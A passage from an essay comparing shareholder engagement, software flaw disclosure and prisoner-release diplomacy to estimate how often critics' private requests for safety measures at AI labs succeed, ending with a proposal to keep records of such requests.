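| A large investor's requests | 18% led to the change | Shares, votes and allied investors | Most critics own no shares |
| Software flaws | Faster repairs after publication | Often a publication date | Many AI disputes have no clear repair |
| Project Zero's reports | 93% repaired | Publication after 90 days | Few critics of labs set a deadline |
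| The campaign for twenty women | More releases than in either comparison group | Inducements from the US government | Campaigners have little to offer a lab |

Of these results, the 13% for environmental and social requests is probably closest to what an ordinary critic could expect when privately requesting a costly safety measure, because those requests also often asked a company to spend money to benefit people outside it. The figure may be too high for AI labs because a large shareholder made the requests. It could also be too low, since many people who work at labs share their critics' worries, and a lab that depends on a few skilled researchers may listen to them more carefully than a manufacturer listens to a fund.

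Some people would call a success rate of 13%, or about one in eight, rare, while others would call it a good reason to try. The milder claim about AI labs, that private pressure rarely works, therefore can't be tested until someone defines "rarely" with a number.

If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with listing on the stock market, their new shareholders may be able to put safety proposals to a vote, and the shareholder studies will become more relevant. How much more relevant depends on whether those shares carry enough votes to worry management.

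The software studies apply best to the flaws that government testers privately reported to OpenAI and Anthropic, though the comparison is imperfect even there. A vendor can often remove a software flaw completely by correcting a few lines of code. A lab usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and may also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The studies apply less well to requests to delay a launch, because there is no agreed fault to repair.

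Diplomats could offer foreign governments something in return for releasing a prisoner. Campaigners can offer praise to a lab, and large customers can offer it business, but neither has as many kinds of incentives to offer as a government. The prisoner study is therefore most informative about what happens after publicity has persuaded a government to act.

The shareholder data also suggest that critics of AI labs may be judging private requests too soon. Half of the investor's successes took more than a year. If its staff had gone to the newspapers about every company that hadn't agreed within three months, many of those companies would have changed after bad publicity, and anyone reading the record would have credited the publicity. Disputes at AI labs often move faster, and a year is a long time to wait when a dangerous product is on sale. But when a lab refuses in March and agrees after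 a news story in June, the refusal may have been an early stage of a slow decision.

The most useful thing to borrow from these fields is the way the researchers got their data. They used records kept by the investors, the clearing house and the American officials, so they didn't have to wait for companies or foreign governments to open their files. People who press AI labs could keep similar records. An evaluator such as METR, or a group of investors, could write down each request before knowing the answer, with the date, the change it wanted and any deadline it set, and later add what the lab did. It could then let a researcher read the file without naming the employees involved.

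Such a file would over-represent organised and persistent people, who may get better results than a junior engineer with a concern. It would also leave out anything the lab decided before the request arrived. But it would include refusals that nobody took to the press and requests that labs granted but never mentioned.
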